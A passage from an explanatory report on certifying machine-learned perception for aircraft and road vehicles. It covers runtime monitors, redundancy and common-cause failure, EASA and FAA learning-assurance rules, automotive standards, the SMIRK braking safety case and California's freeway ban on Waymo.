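EASA wants developers to monitor a network's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) address the internal representation, again for runway corners, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. Their network divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. They found 512 recurring patterns in these numbers, called features, and can approximate the numbers for any patch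 by combining eight features. Some features respond to runway edges or painted markings, others to the colours of a particular image source.

A feature counted as relevant to the task if it appeared about equally often in images from all four data sources. By this measure, relevant features accounted for 82 percent of the network's reliance when locating corners. But a version trained from scratch scored 80 percent and had a much larger average error (7.4 pixels instead of 4.4), so a high score doesn't show that a network is accurate. An irrelevant feature, such as clear skies, could also be counted as relevant if all four sources share it.

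The monitor checks whether enough of the right features are present. It rates every image as untrustworthy by default, and each of about 34 selected features can only raise that rating. The researchers cropped each of 47,472 test images twice, once with the runway in view and once with all four runway corners outside the frame. The monitor rated the image with the runway higher in 96 percent of random pairs with one image of each kind (an AUROC of 0.96).

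Valentin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.96, but not a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. If the scores for good and bad images followed bell curves of equal width, this AUROC would mean catching about 56 percent of the bad images while rejecting 1 percent of the good ones. At 30 images a second, that rejection rate would cause a false alarm about every three seconds. Averaging over consecutive images would help less than if their errors were independent.

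The test was also fairly easy, because the bad images had no corners to find. In use, a network may misplace the corners of a runway that is in view. Valentin and colleagues note that an error of more than two pixels can make the aircraft's estimated position wrong by hundreds of metres, and their network's median error was 1.9 pixels. This monitor therefore can't replace a check on geometry.

### Two channels are not twice as many nines

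Engineers can install a second channel, such as a lidar beside a camera, instead of judging one network's output. Suppose each channel misses an obstacle on one occasion in 10,000, and the car is in danger only if both miss it. If the failures are independent, the probability that both miss it is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

Now suppose that a share β of each channel's failures has a cause that disables every channel at once. With p = 10⁻⁴, the probability that both fail is approximately

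βp + ((1 − β)p)².

For β = 1 percent, the first term is 10⁻⁶ and the second about 10⁻⁸, so the result is a hundred times worse than with independence. Adding a third channel hardly changes this result.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels | Three channels | Occasions needed to demonstrate the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² | No finite number |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
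| 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |

The last column uses the zero-failure bound. To show with 95 percent confidence that β is below 1 percent, engineers need to see 300 failures of one channel, none of them shared. If the channel fails once in 10,000 occasions, that takes 3 million occasions. Bloomfield and Rushby call the simple multiplication "simplistic". Like Butler and Finelli, they say that no feasible test can validate independence, though engineers can justify modest confidence in it.

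Channels can fail together even without a common fault. Suppose fog is present on 1 percent of occasions, and a camera and a lidar each fail once in 200 occasions in fog and once in 20,000 otherwise. Each fails about once in 10,000 occasions overall. Even if their failures in fog are independent, both fail with a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 25 times what it would be if their failures were independent overall.

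Combining sensors that work differently helps. For example, darkness affects a camera but not a lidar, which supplies its own light. Running two copies of the same network helps much less, because both copies make the same mistakes. Networks with different designs also share weaknesses if they were trained on similar images, so a sticker attack that fools one is more likely to work on another. Bloomfield and Rushby add that some scenes are hard to interpret, so every channel may get them wrong. They accept that combinations of networks are generally more reliable than single ones, but say it is hard to show how much more reliable a particular combination is.

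The software that combines the channels can also be a common cause of failure. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman pushing a bicycle. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and its lidar 5.2 seconds before. But the software that combined their results kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path.

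### Where a stop is safe

A monitor helps only if the vehicle has something safe to do when the alarm sounds. A slow floor robot can cut power to its wheels and stop. A train can stop safely if the signals keep other trains away. A car can usually stop within seconds, but stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. San Francisco has also reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders.

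Because an aircraft has to keep flying, the recovery function must make it climb away and approach again if the camera loses the runway. This takes fuel, enough height and guidance that doesn't depend on the camera. If that guidance comes from satellites, jamming the signal removes the fallback. Under ASTM's coverage rule, the applicant must show that a recovery function works at every point on the approach where the network is in use, including the last few metres above the ground.

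False alarms can cause harm even when stopping is possible. Suppose a car's detector makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor catches 99 percent of these errors. If every uncaught error injures someone, that is 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour. Suppose the monitor also raises a false alarm every 100 hours, and one sudden stop in 10,000 causes an injury. The false alarms then add another 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour. Making the monitor more sensitive would reduce injuries from uncaught errors but could easily increase injuries from false alarms by more. About 99 percent of the monitor's alarms are false, so a human supervisor would soon learn to ignore them.

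### Bloomfield and Rushby's case for layers

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a dilemma in choosing a guard. Engineers can fully verify a guard that uses no machine learning, but it will intervene crudely, perhaps too often for passengers to accept. A guard that uses machine learning can detect trouble earlier and respond more gently, but nobody can verify it to the same standard. Bloomfield and Rushby propose using both in layers, following the design of nuclear power stations, where the normal control system runs the plant, a limitation system steers it back towards safe conditions, and a separately verified shutdown system stops it if the others fail.

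In a car, the outer layer would be a conventionally engineered emergency brake. A second learned system, used only for safety, would sit between the brake and the main driving system. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine an object ahead that the main system classifies as a cardboard box and plans to drive over. The emergency brake would detect an obstacle without identifying it and stop the car hard. The middle layer would also detect an unidentified obstacle, but it could have changed lanes well before the brake engaged.

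The middle layer doesn't need strong evidence, because its job is to make emergency stops rare. Suppose the main system gets into trouble once every 100 hours and the middle layer resolves 90 percent of these cases. The emergency brake then has to act once every 1,000 hours. Engineers could check the 90 percent figure to within about five percentage points with 140 independent cases. The middle layer needs its own perception, since otherwise it will miss the same pedestrians as the main system.

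The outer layer is the weak point. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted crashes between human drivers into 37 categories, and a forward-looking brake addresses only some of them. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against cars crossing at a junction. The number of crash types may matter less because a car can only brake or swerve in the last second, but it still has to detect the danger in time and choose correctly. For any hazard that conventional software can't detect, the car depends on its learned layers, and Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence in those.

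## How aircraft perception is certified

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, so the manufacturer has to complete the evidence for a learned runway camera before the camera enters service. Waymo, by contrast, collected much of its evidence while its taxis were already carrying customers. An aircraft manufacturer has only test flights, simulation and its development records, and test flights can't show that the most serious failures are as rare as required. Authorities therefore rely heavily on development assurance, evidence that the applicant followed a rigorous process.

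Like traceability, structural coverage fails for neural networks. It is the share of a program's statements and branches that tests have run, and engineers measure it in conventional software because a branch that no test reaches may contain a mistake or serve no requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every image exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100 percent coverage. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, so they see certification from the applicant's side. In an earlier talk, Cofer (2023) noted that coverage also can't reveal unintended behaviour or gaps in the training data.

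### Learning assurance, from requirements to flight

EASA wants to replace the lost evidence with *learning assurance*, which means planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the network performs as required, including on new and slightly disturbed inputs. EASA began developing the idea with Daedalean and called their first joint report, published in 2020, a first major step.

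Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm goes down from the system's requirements to the code, and the right arm goes up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data, the training and the trained model, making a W.

The process starts with requirements for the whole system. For the runway camera, a hazard analysis like that of Durand and colleagues allows one failure in 10,000 approaches. Engineers turn this into requirements for the network, such as how accurately it must locate the corners and in which conditions (the component's ODD). They also write requirements for the data, including how accurate the labels must be. Reviewers can check these documents for gaps. If they omit low sun, for example, the camera may pass every later step without being tested in it.

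Engineers then collect images and check them against the data requirements. For the runway camera, they count the images for each range of distance, light and weather, and record the results of label checks and which landing each image came from. A company might use AI to label the corners. In a paper for authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests that this tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise the company would have to qualify the tool, with a rigour that depends on the risk.

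Training yields the weights and a record of how the engineers produced them, including the versions of the data and software. If the camera misses a runway in service, investigators can check whether the training images included similar runways. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, an applicant has to qualify the training software only if the applicant claims that it reliably produces a safe model. EASA prefers applicants to rely on that software as little as possible and to concentrate on the frozen network that will fly.

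The next step is to verify that network on images that played no part in training. EASA asks for measured accuracy, a numerical bound on the error for new inputs, and evidence that small disturbances have little effect. This is the first direct evidence of how the network behaves, but there can be little of it. Durand and colleagues reserved images from nine flights for their final test. Even if the detector had worked on all nine, the zero-failure calculation would show only that it fails on fewer than 28 percent of flights. Proofs of robustness don't make up for the small number of test flights, because a proof about one image usually covers only tiny camera movements.

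Engineers then move the network from the training computers to the much smaller one in the aircraft. They may store each weight with fewer digits and compile the program for a different chip. The usual standards for airborne software and hardware still apply, but meeting them doesn't show that the new version computes the same function as the old one. The applicant therefore has to document each conversion and show that it does no harm. For the runway camera, engineers can run the same images through both versions and compare where each places the runway's corners, since even a two-pixel difference would matter.

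Developers repeat the tests on the aircraft's own computer and then in flight, with the real lens, vibration and weather. These tests measure timing as well as accuracy, because a correct position that arrives a second late is of little use to an autopilot. The FAA and Daedalean tried out the W-shaped process in a joint project on landing guidance for small aircraft. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* describes flight tests in which the system identified runways from its training data and others that were not in that data. Success on the new runways is better evidence of generalisation, though the same team chose both sets.

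Finally, independent reviewers check the data against the ODD again, because the domain may have changed since the earlier check. For example, flight tests might show that wet asphalt makes the markings hard to see, and engineers might add wetness to the list of conditions. The reviewers would then look for wet runways in both the training and test images.

Some of this evidence is hard to produce, so EASA commissioned a research project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval). It studied methods and tools for assessing how well a model generalises, whether the data are complete and representative, and how robust the model is. EASA calls these topics "central to making AI assurance practicable". One aim was to find a practical way to produce the numerical bound on generalisation that the guidance requires. An applicant will probably get this bound from a held-out test set, so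 its reliability depends on the data in that set. If the test set contains no images taken in low sun, the network will appear to generalise better than it does, and testing with small pixel changes is unlikely to expose the problem.

### Where the rules stand

EASA also sorts learned systems by how much they leave to people. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it works with a person who supervises it, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. Level 0 is for automation that has no part in decisions. A camera that shows the pilot where the runway is would be at level 1, and a system that lands the aircraft after the pilot has collapsed would be at level 3. These levels are separate from the development assurance levels A to D, which depend on how much harm a failure could cause.

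| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's formal proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Assistance and human–AI teaming (levels 1 and 2) | Published 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; responses still pending in September |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation (level 3) and more kinds of AI | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
| Industry standard ED-324 / ARP6983 | Supervised models that don't learn in use, up to level C | Draft in early December 2026; target date 31 December |

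EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the European Union's AI Act. It sets general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and a second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that it had still not been published in September. EASA's concept papers are non-binding guidance. Until the rules are final, EASA handles applications case by case, with special conditions based on that guidance.

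The proposed Issue 03 is the first to explore level 3. EASA (2026) expects it to enable operations in which the responsible person is elsewhere or not involved at all. Xwing's autonomous cargo aircraft would probably be level 3. Issue 03 also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to AI based on explicit logic.

ED-324 is meant to give applicants one process for learned components that both EASA and the FAA accept, as DO-178C does for software. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has worked on AI in aviation since 2019. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists 31 December 2026 for the standard and mid-2027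 for the accompanying reports, which will contain supporting information and worked examples. Applicants may therefore have to use the standard for several months before they can see how the committee would apply it.

The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors, which EUROCAE plans to cover in separate reports. A runway camera could therefore meet every objective without any evidence of how it responds when someone paints a false runway edge.

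### What the level C ceiling means for landing

Level C is for functions whose failure would have major effects. Under the draft presented in August 2025, applicants still have to do the usual hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if the assessment gives a level higher than C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not yet agreed on levels A and B, and that EASA will at first accept only applications in which no part of a learned component is at either level.

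Durand and colleagues' hazard analysis classifies failure to detect the runway as major because other equipment also measures the aircraft's position. A camera in that role could be at level C. If the camera alone guides the landing, in cloud and close to the ground, a wrong position could destroy the aircraft, so the function would need level A or B. An old development plan from Daedalean similarly gave level C to landing guidance that assists a pilot and level B to a later version that would control the aircraft directly in an emergency. The first issue of ED-324 could cover the version that assists a pilot but not the one that controls the aircraft.

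An applicant might try to keep the camera in an automatic landing system at level C by adding an independent channel that meets the higher level. EASA does not relax its requirements merely because the network is one part of a larger system, so the applicant would have to show that the other channel can prevent an accident when the camera is wrong. That channel would probably use satellite navigation or the airport's radio beams. But a camera is most useful when those are unavailable, for example when the satellite signal is jammed, and the system then has no working channel that meets the higher level.

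The ceiling is close to the limit of what testing could demonstrate. By the zero-failure bound, showing that a major failure happens less than once in 100,000 hours requires 300,000 hours without one. A fleet could accumulate that many hours, though it is a lot for a test programme. The two more severe categories need at least 30 million hours. Conventional software can enter those categories because authorities accept evidence about the development process where testing is impractical. The committee has not agreed that learning assurance is strong enough to fill the same role.

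### The FAA's approach and the first products

EASA is writing general rules before it approves many products, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out this approach and distinguishes learned AI, whose weights stay fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. The agency will start with learned AI. It wants to use existing regulations as far as possible and to begin where failures do the least harm. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's view that experimental aircraft can provide experience without the assurance that scheduled passenger flights would need.

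Existing regulations can require new kinds of evidence. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that the safety of machine-learning systems cannot rest on traditional design assurance. The FAA and the company therefore agree on suitable evidence for each new application and record the agreement in an *issue paper*. This process is flexible, but the next company can't be sure of getting the same terms. A bill before the U.S. Congress in February 2026 would direct the FAA to create stable policy on subjects that often appear in issue papers.

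The FAA has approved one such paper for a neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D. Collins described the network's operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, see this as proof that learned software can pass through the existing system. The approval is weaker evidence for perception, because the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm and engineers can presumably calculate the right answer for any input, which nobody can do for photographs.

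The perception product closest to approval seems to be PilotEye, from Daedalean and the American avionics company Avidyne. It uses a camera to detect aircraft, birds and other hazards, and alerts the pilot. It supplements existing traffic-avoidance equipment, and Daedalean planned to certify its traffic detection at level C. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, published in October 2025, reported that the product had passed two of four audits by the FAA and EASA. The first two audits usually cover planning and development, and the last two cover verification and the final review. AOPA added that no authority had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. No company appears to have announced an approval for learned perception since then.

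Daedalean's target dates for certifying its traffic detection have slipped repeatedly. The company originally planned to certify it in 2023. According to *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), its chief executive said at the 2025 Paris Airshow that the company was aiming for the end of that year. He described a process much like the one EASA wants, in which engineers train the network on one data set, verify it on another and then lock it. They can improve it later, but only by loading a new version on the ground.

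Even level C is demanding for a product like this. Sourcehere, a vendor, lists more than 1,200 hours of test flights for Daedalean's traffic detection. If the system had no dangerous failure in 1,200 hours, the zero-failure bound would still allow a rate of one every 400 hours, which is 250 times the rate allowed for a major failure. Recorded encounters and simulation can add evidence, but much of the argument has to come from the development process.

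### Process and behaviour

The FAA's main objection to ED-324 is that it emphasises how developers work more than what the finished network does. A careful team can complete every step and still produce a detector that misses runways in low sun. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the network and then show that the deployed system meets them:

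| Characteristic | Possible evidence for the runway camera |
|---|---|
| Precision | Distance in pixels between the predicted corners and the labelled ones |
| Behaviour | What the network reports inside its ODD, and also outside it |
| Expected error | Average corner error on landings it has never seen |
| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how far its output can be trusted |
| Sensitivity | How far the corners move when the image changes slightly |
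| Data completeness | Images from every part of the ODD |

Authorities approve conventional avionics largely on process evidence, so it may seem unfair to accept a rigorous process as evidence for a flight-control program but reject it for a neural network. An industry participant quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* also sees no need to reinvent assurance, but for a different reason. He would verify every feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network.

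With both conventional avionics software and learned perception, assessors infer from how a system was developed that it will work in situations nobody has tested. With conventional software, though, reviewers can also read the code. If the program lowers the landing gear below a certain speed, a reviewer can see what it will do at every speed. The records of a training run may be as thorough as those of conventional development, but nobody can use them to work out what the network will report at an unfamiliar runway. Authorities also have some idea of how well conventionally developed software performs because it has been in service for decades, whereas learning assurance has no such history.

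The FAA's objection goes too far if it treats process and behaviour as alternatives. SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds, so applicants who follow their standard have to measure behaviour too. The FAA's six characteristics also depend on a sound process. An error rate on supposedly unseen landings is unreliable if the training set included frames from those landings, and only the development records can rule that out. EASA similarly says that a model's behaviour can't be separated from its data and training.

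At level C, an applicant can combine measurements with process evidence, and service experience can later show whether that was enough. A hundred aircraft each flying 1,000 hours a year would accumulate 300,000 hours in three years, enough to check the rate for a major failure, provided that the company does not change the weights and someone notices every failure. At level A, the same fleet would need 30,000 years, so the argument would rest almost entirely on process evidence.

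## How road vehicle perception is approved

In the safety case for approval, car makers list the hazards, meaning situations in which the vehicle could hurt someone, and argue that the remaining risk from each is acceptable. A pedestrian detector contributes to at least two hazards, because the car may fail to brake for a person or may brake hard when there is no reason to. Four voluntary standards shape the argument, and none sets a maximum miss rate.

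| Standard | Concern | What it requires for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Harm caused by faults | Protection against, for example, memory errors that alter the weights and mistakes in the code that runs the network |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Harm when nothing is broken | A search for conditions that make the detector fail, such as low sun, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
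| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the network, suitable data, and evidence that the trained network meets the requirements |
| UL 4600 (2023 edition) | The safety case for the whole autonomous product | A complete argument, an independent assessment, and measurements in service that could prove the argument wrong |

### What each standard adds

ISO 26262 sets a hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from its severity (graded 0 to 3), exposure (0 to 4) and controllability (0 to 3, where 3 means hardly anyone could prevent the harm). In effect, engineers add the three grades. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

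In their safety case for SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system, Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but easy to control, because the driver can still brake. Illustrative grades of 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 1 for controllability add up to 8, or level B. They rated braking without cause as slightly less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract. Illustrative grades of 2, 4 and 3 add up to 9, or level C. In a car with no driver, nobody else can brake for the missed pedestrian, so the total for that hazard rises to 10, or level D, even though the network is the same.

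Salay and Czarnecki considered components that have no specification, and also components that have a complete specification but whose workings nobody can interpret. By their weighting, 97 percent of ISO 26262's testing methods would still apply to the second kind, but only 26 percent of its verification methods would. So even with a perfect definition of a pedestrian, most of the standard's verification methods could not be used on a neural network.

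ISO 21448, the standard for *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers cases such as a network missing a pedestrian in low sun, which does not count as a fault under ISO 26262. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, which can set off dangerous behaviour. If low sun is one, they can add a radar, restrict where the car drives, or show that the risk is already small enough. They also search for dangerous scenarios that nobody has listed and estimate how often the car will meet one. The standard excludes deliberate attacks.

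ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model, here the perception network, and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still covers the conventional parts and the vehicle function as a whole, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that developers derive the network's safety requirements from, among other things, the requirements for the larger system and a definition of the possible inputs.

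*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the network. The paper adds that this assumption fails for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over.

UL 4600 covers the whole safety case. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the case has to address, but it lets the manufacturer choose the design, the tests and the acceptable risk. It helps an assessor more with finding a missing topic, such as pedestrians in wheelchairs, than with deciding how many wheelchair users the test data should contain.

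### One claim and its evidence

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator, but its safety case is one of the few that anyone can read in full. The system's radar detects objects on a collision course. When an object is less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the novelty check, rejects detected objects that look unlike the training images. If a detected pedestrian passes this check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

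The operational design domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, a maximum speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Even so, the argument needed 34 pieces of evidence under a process from the University of York. Borg and colleagues also report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability.

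The claim that the car detects pedestrians in time breaks down as follows:

1. The car brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
2. The perception component therefore identifies every pedestrian whom the radar places less than four seconds from a collision. At 70 km/h, four seconds is 78 metres.
3. In single images, the component stays within numerical limits on errors, mostly at distances of up to 80 metres.
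4. Tests on 208,884 images that played no part in training show that it does.

A different company from the one that trained the network ran these tests:

| Measurement | Limit | Network alone | With novelty check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
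| Runs of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component with the novelty check meets every requirement, but the result in the last row is doubtful. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of runs, while the test used a limit of 3 percent. The measured rate of 2.3 percent meets only the looser limit.

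The novelty check was necessary because the network alone produced too many false detections. But it also rejected real people, nearly all of them men. Across all distances, the number of missed images of men rose from 54 to 2,600 out of about 67,600, while the number of missed images of women rose only from 74 to 87. This difference is not visible in the overall miss rate. SMIRK also ignores an object permanently once the check has rejected it, so one wrong rejection could prevent the car from braking for that person.

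Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations to cover every pair of conditions. The car began braking at the first possible moment in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. Better perception could not have prevented one of these collisions, in which the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h. The car hardly slowed before the impact.

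The zero-failure bound still allows a detection failure rate of up to about 11 percent after 25 successes, even if the scenarios were a random sample. The images offer far more data, but they all come from one simulator, which contains only what programmers add to it. The researchers had to add cylinders to the training images before the network could tell pedestrians from simple shapes.

The step from the second claim to the third is the weakest. Borg and colleagues took the 93 percent from an example in the York guidance and used earlier research to set the limit on misses. They checked that the car performed well with these values, but didn't derive them from an acceptable number of injuries.

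### From missed frames to crashes

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, provide a way to make that derivation. For each hazard, they multiply three quantities:

crash risk ≤ exposure × probability of a dangerous series of misses × probability that such a series causes a crash.

They add the results for all hazards, plus an allowance for any hazards they have overlooked. Their worked example is a car that uses lidar to detect a stopped car as it approaches at up to 40 km/h. Once the car has begun to brake gently, a 0.48-second interruption in detection at the worst moment is enough to cause a crash. At ten frames a second, that is five frames. The tracking software keeps tracking the stopped car for nine missed frames, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames.

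The longest approach contains 55 frames. Salay and colleagues measured the detector's miss rate on recorded frames, took a cautious upper limit for it, and calculated the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames, assuming independence:

| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Upper limit | Probability of at least 14 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
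| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3 percent of the total. Weighting the two rows accordingly gives a probability of about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Salay and colleagues then assume one approach every 500 metres and that every dangerous series ends in a crash, which gives a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

That figure is the probability per frame. At 40 km/h, the car makes 80 approaches an hour, so the limit allows one crash every 125 hours. The true rate may be much lower, because several of the assumptions are cautious. Crowded scenes contribute almost 90 percent of the total because only 67 test frames were crowded, even though the detector had a slightly lower miss rate in them. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured miss rate, the limit would fall to about a ninth of its current value. Engineers can therefore use the calculation to decide which data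 to collect next.

The independence assumption is not cautious, and Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for cars with unusual shapes. If the detector never recognised one stopped car in 10,000, the limit would double, and testing on more frames of ordinary cars wouldn't reveal the problem.

The same chain could support the claim about pedestrians. Engineers would need to know how often people step in front of the car, how many misses leave too little room to stop, and how often the detector produces that many misses for the same person. SMIRK's requirement on runs of five images is a step towards the last, but nobody has connected it to a crash rate.

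### Does a lidar target hold in the rain?

A detector may meet a target in one condition and miss it in another. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report when a network meets its requirements in only part of its input space. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, October 2026) develops a test for this and applies it to lidar detectors trained on two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes.

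The software discards any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold, and their target is that, on average, at most 1 percent of the accepted detections in a frame are false. They chose the threshold in one condition, used it unchanged in another, and calculated a confidence interval for the new error rate. The target is met if the whole interval is below 1 percent and missed if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

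When Patel and Jung counted every frame as independent, 168 of 240 tests were conclusive. For example, one threshold kept errors just under a 10 percent limit in clear weather, but errors rose to about 17 percent in rain. Frames from the same recording are not independent, however, and when Patel and Jung counted each recording as one unit, only five of the 240 tests were conclusive, all of them at the 10 percent limit. They could no longer show that any threshold met or failed the stricter 1 percent target in a new condition.

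Their calculation of the data required explains why. At a limit of 1 percent, engineers need at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, even if none contains an error. The nuScenes validation data include 24 daytime recordings in rain, each about 20 seconds long. A manufacturer that recorded at random and found these conditions as often as in the nuScenes data would need more than 4,000 recordings to get enough of them. Recording deliberately in the rain would be much quicker.

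When a transferred threshold appeared to meet the 1 percent target, counted in frames, it kept at most 29 percent of the correct detections. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second target for missed objects, which is more important than the first for a pedestrian detector, though they did not test one.

### Four legal routes

The standards describe how to build an argument, but the law determines who has to accept it and when.

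| Route | Before the car goes on the road | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| European type approval | An authority approves the vehicle type | The manufacturer reports on safety in service, and the authority can withdraw approval |
| US federal law | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | The regulator investigates defects and can require a recall |
| California permits | The state permits testing, then driverless testing, then deployment | The state can restrict or suspend a permit |
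| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government authorises the vehicle and names a company responsible for its driving | Inspectors investigate incidents, and the government can impose penalties |

The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles initially allowed approval of up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. A manufacturer has to justify its own limit on risk, and the rules give an unusually explicit benchmark as an example, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the zero-failure bound, showing on the road that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, so an approval authority has to rely mainly on audits, documents and selected tests.

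The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed the technical regulation together, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers must run audited safety management over the vehicle's whole life, test the vehicle rigorously, monitor it in service and record data. The rules start in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Countries can build the same requirements into their own systems, including self-certification, so a global technical regulation doesn't oblige the United States to introduce type approval.

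Under US federal law, a manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and no authority checks a perception network before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act if it later finds an unreasonable risk to safety. The lack of a pre-sale check lets companies improve their systems quickly, but some of the evidence about a detector's weaknesses comes from crashes.

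Britain's act calls for safety principles that require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter benchmark than the average driver's crash rate. The government plans to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Until the government has applied the principles to real vehicles, it will be hard to say what evidence about perception is enough.

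### Waymo on the freeway

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the DMV as citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", which had continued despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site.

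The DMV's stated reason describes what the cars did without identifying a technical cause. The cars may have missed the cones and signs, or detected them and misjudged which lanes were closed. If Waymo had excluded active closures from the operational design domain, the cars also failed to respond correctly when they left that domain.

A perception failure seems less likely with the patrol cars, because the Waymo car tried to drive around them and so had presumably detected them as vehicles. A list of vehicles with correct positions and speeds can still omit that police are deliberately slowing traffic. If that happened, the specification was incomplete or the planner did not use information it had.

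The restriction narrows the domain in a way the car can easily check. A map and satellite navigation show whether a road is a freeway, but the car has to recognise a new construction closure with its own sensors unless someone reports it. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped Waymo's freeway rides in California. Waymo also paused its freeway service in other states.

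The ban applied at once to every Waymo car in the state, although only a few had been involved. That is reasonable for cars that run the same software. The ban is also consistent with Waymo's low crash rate, because the published comparison excludes freeways and dangerous manoeuvres that don't end in a crash.

### Recalls and poor visibility

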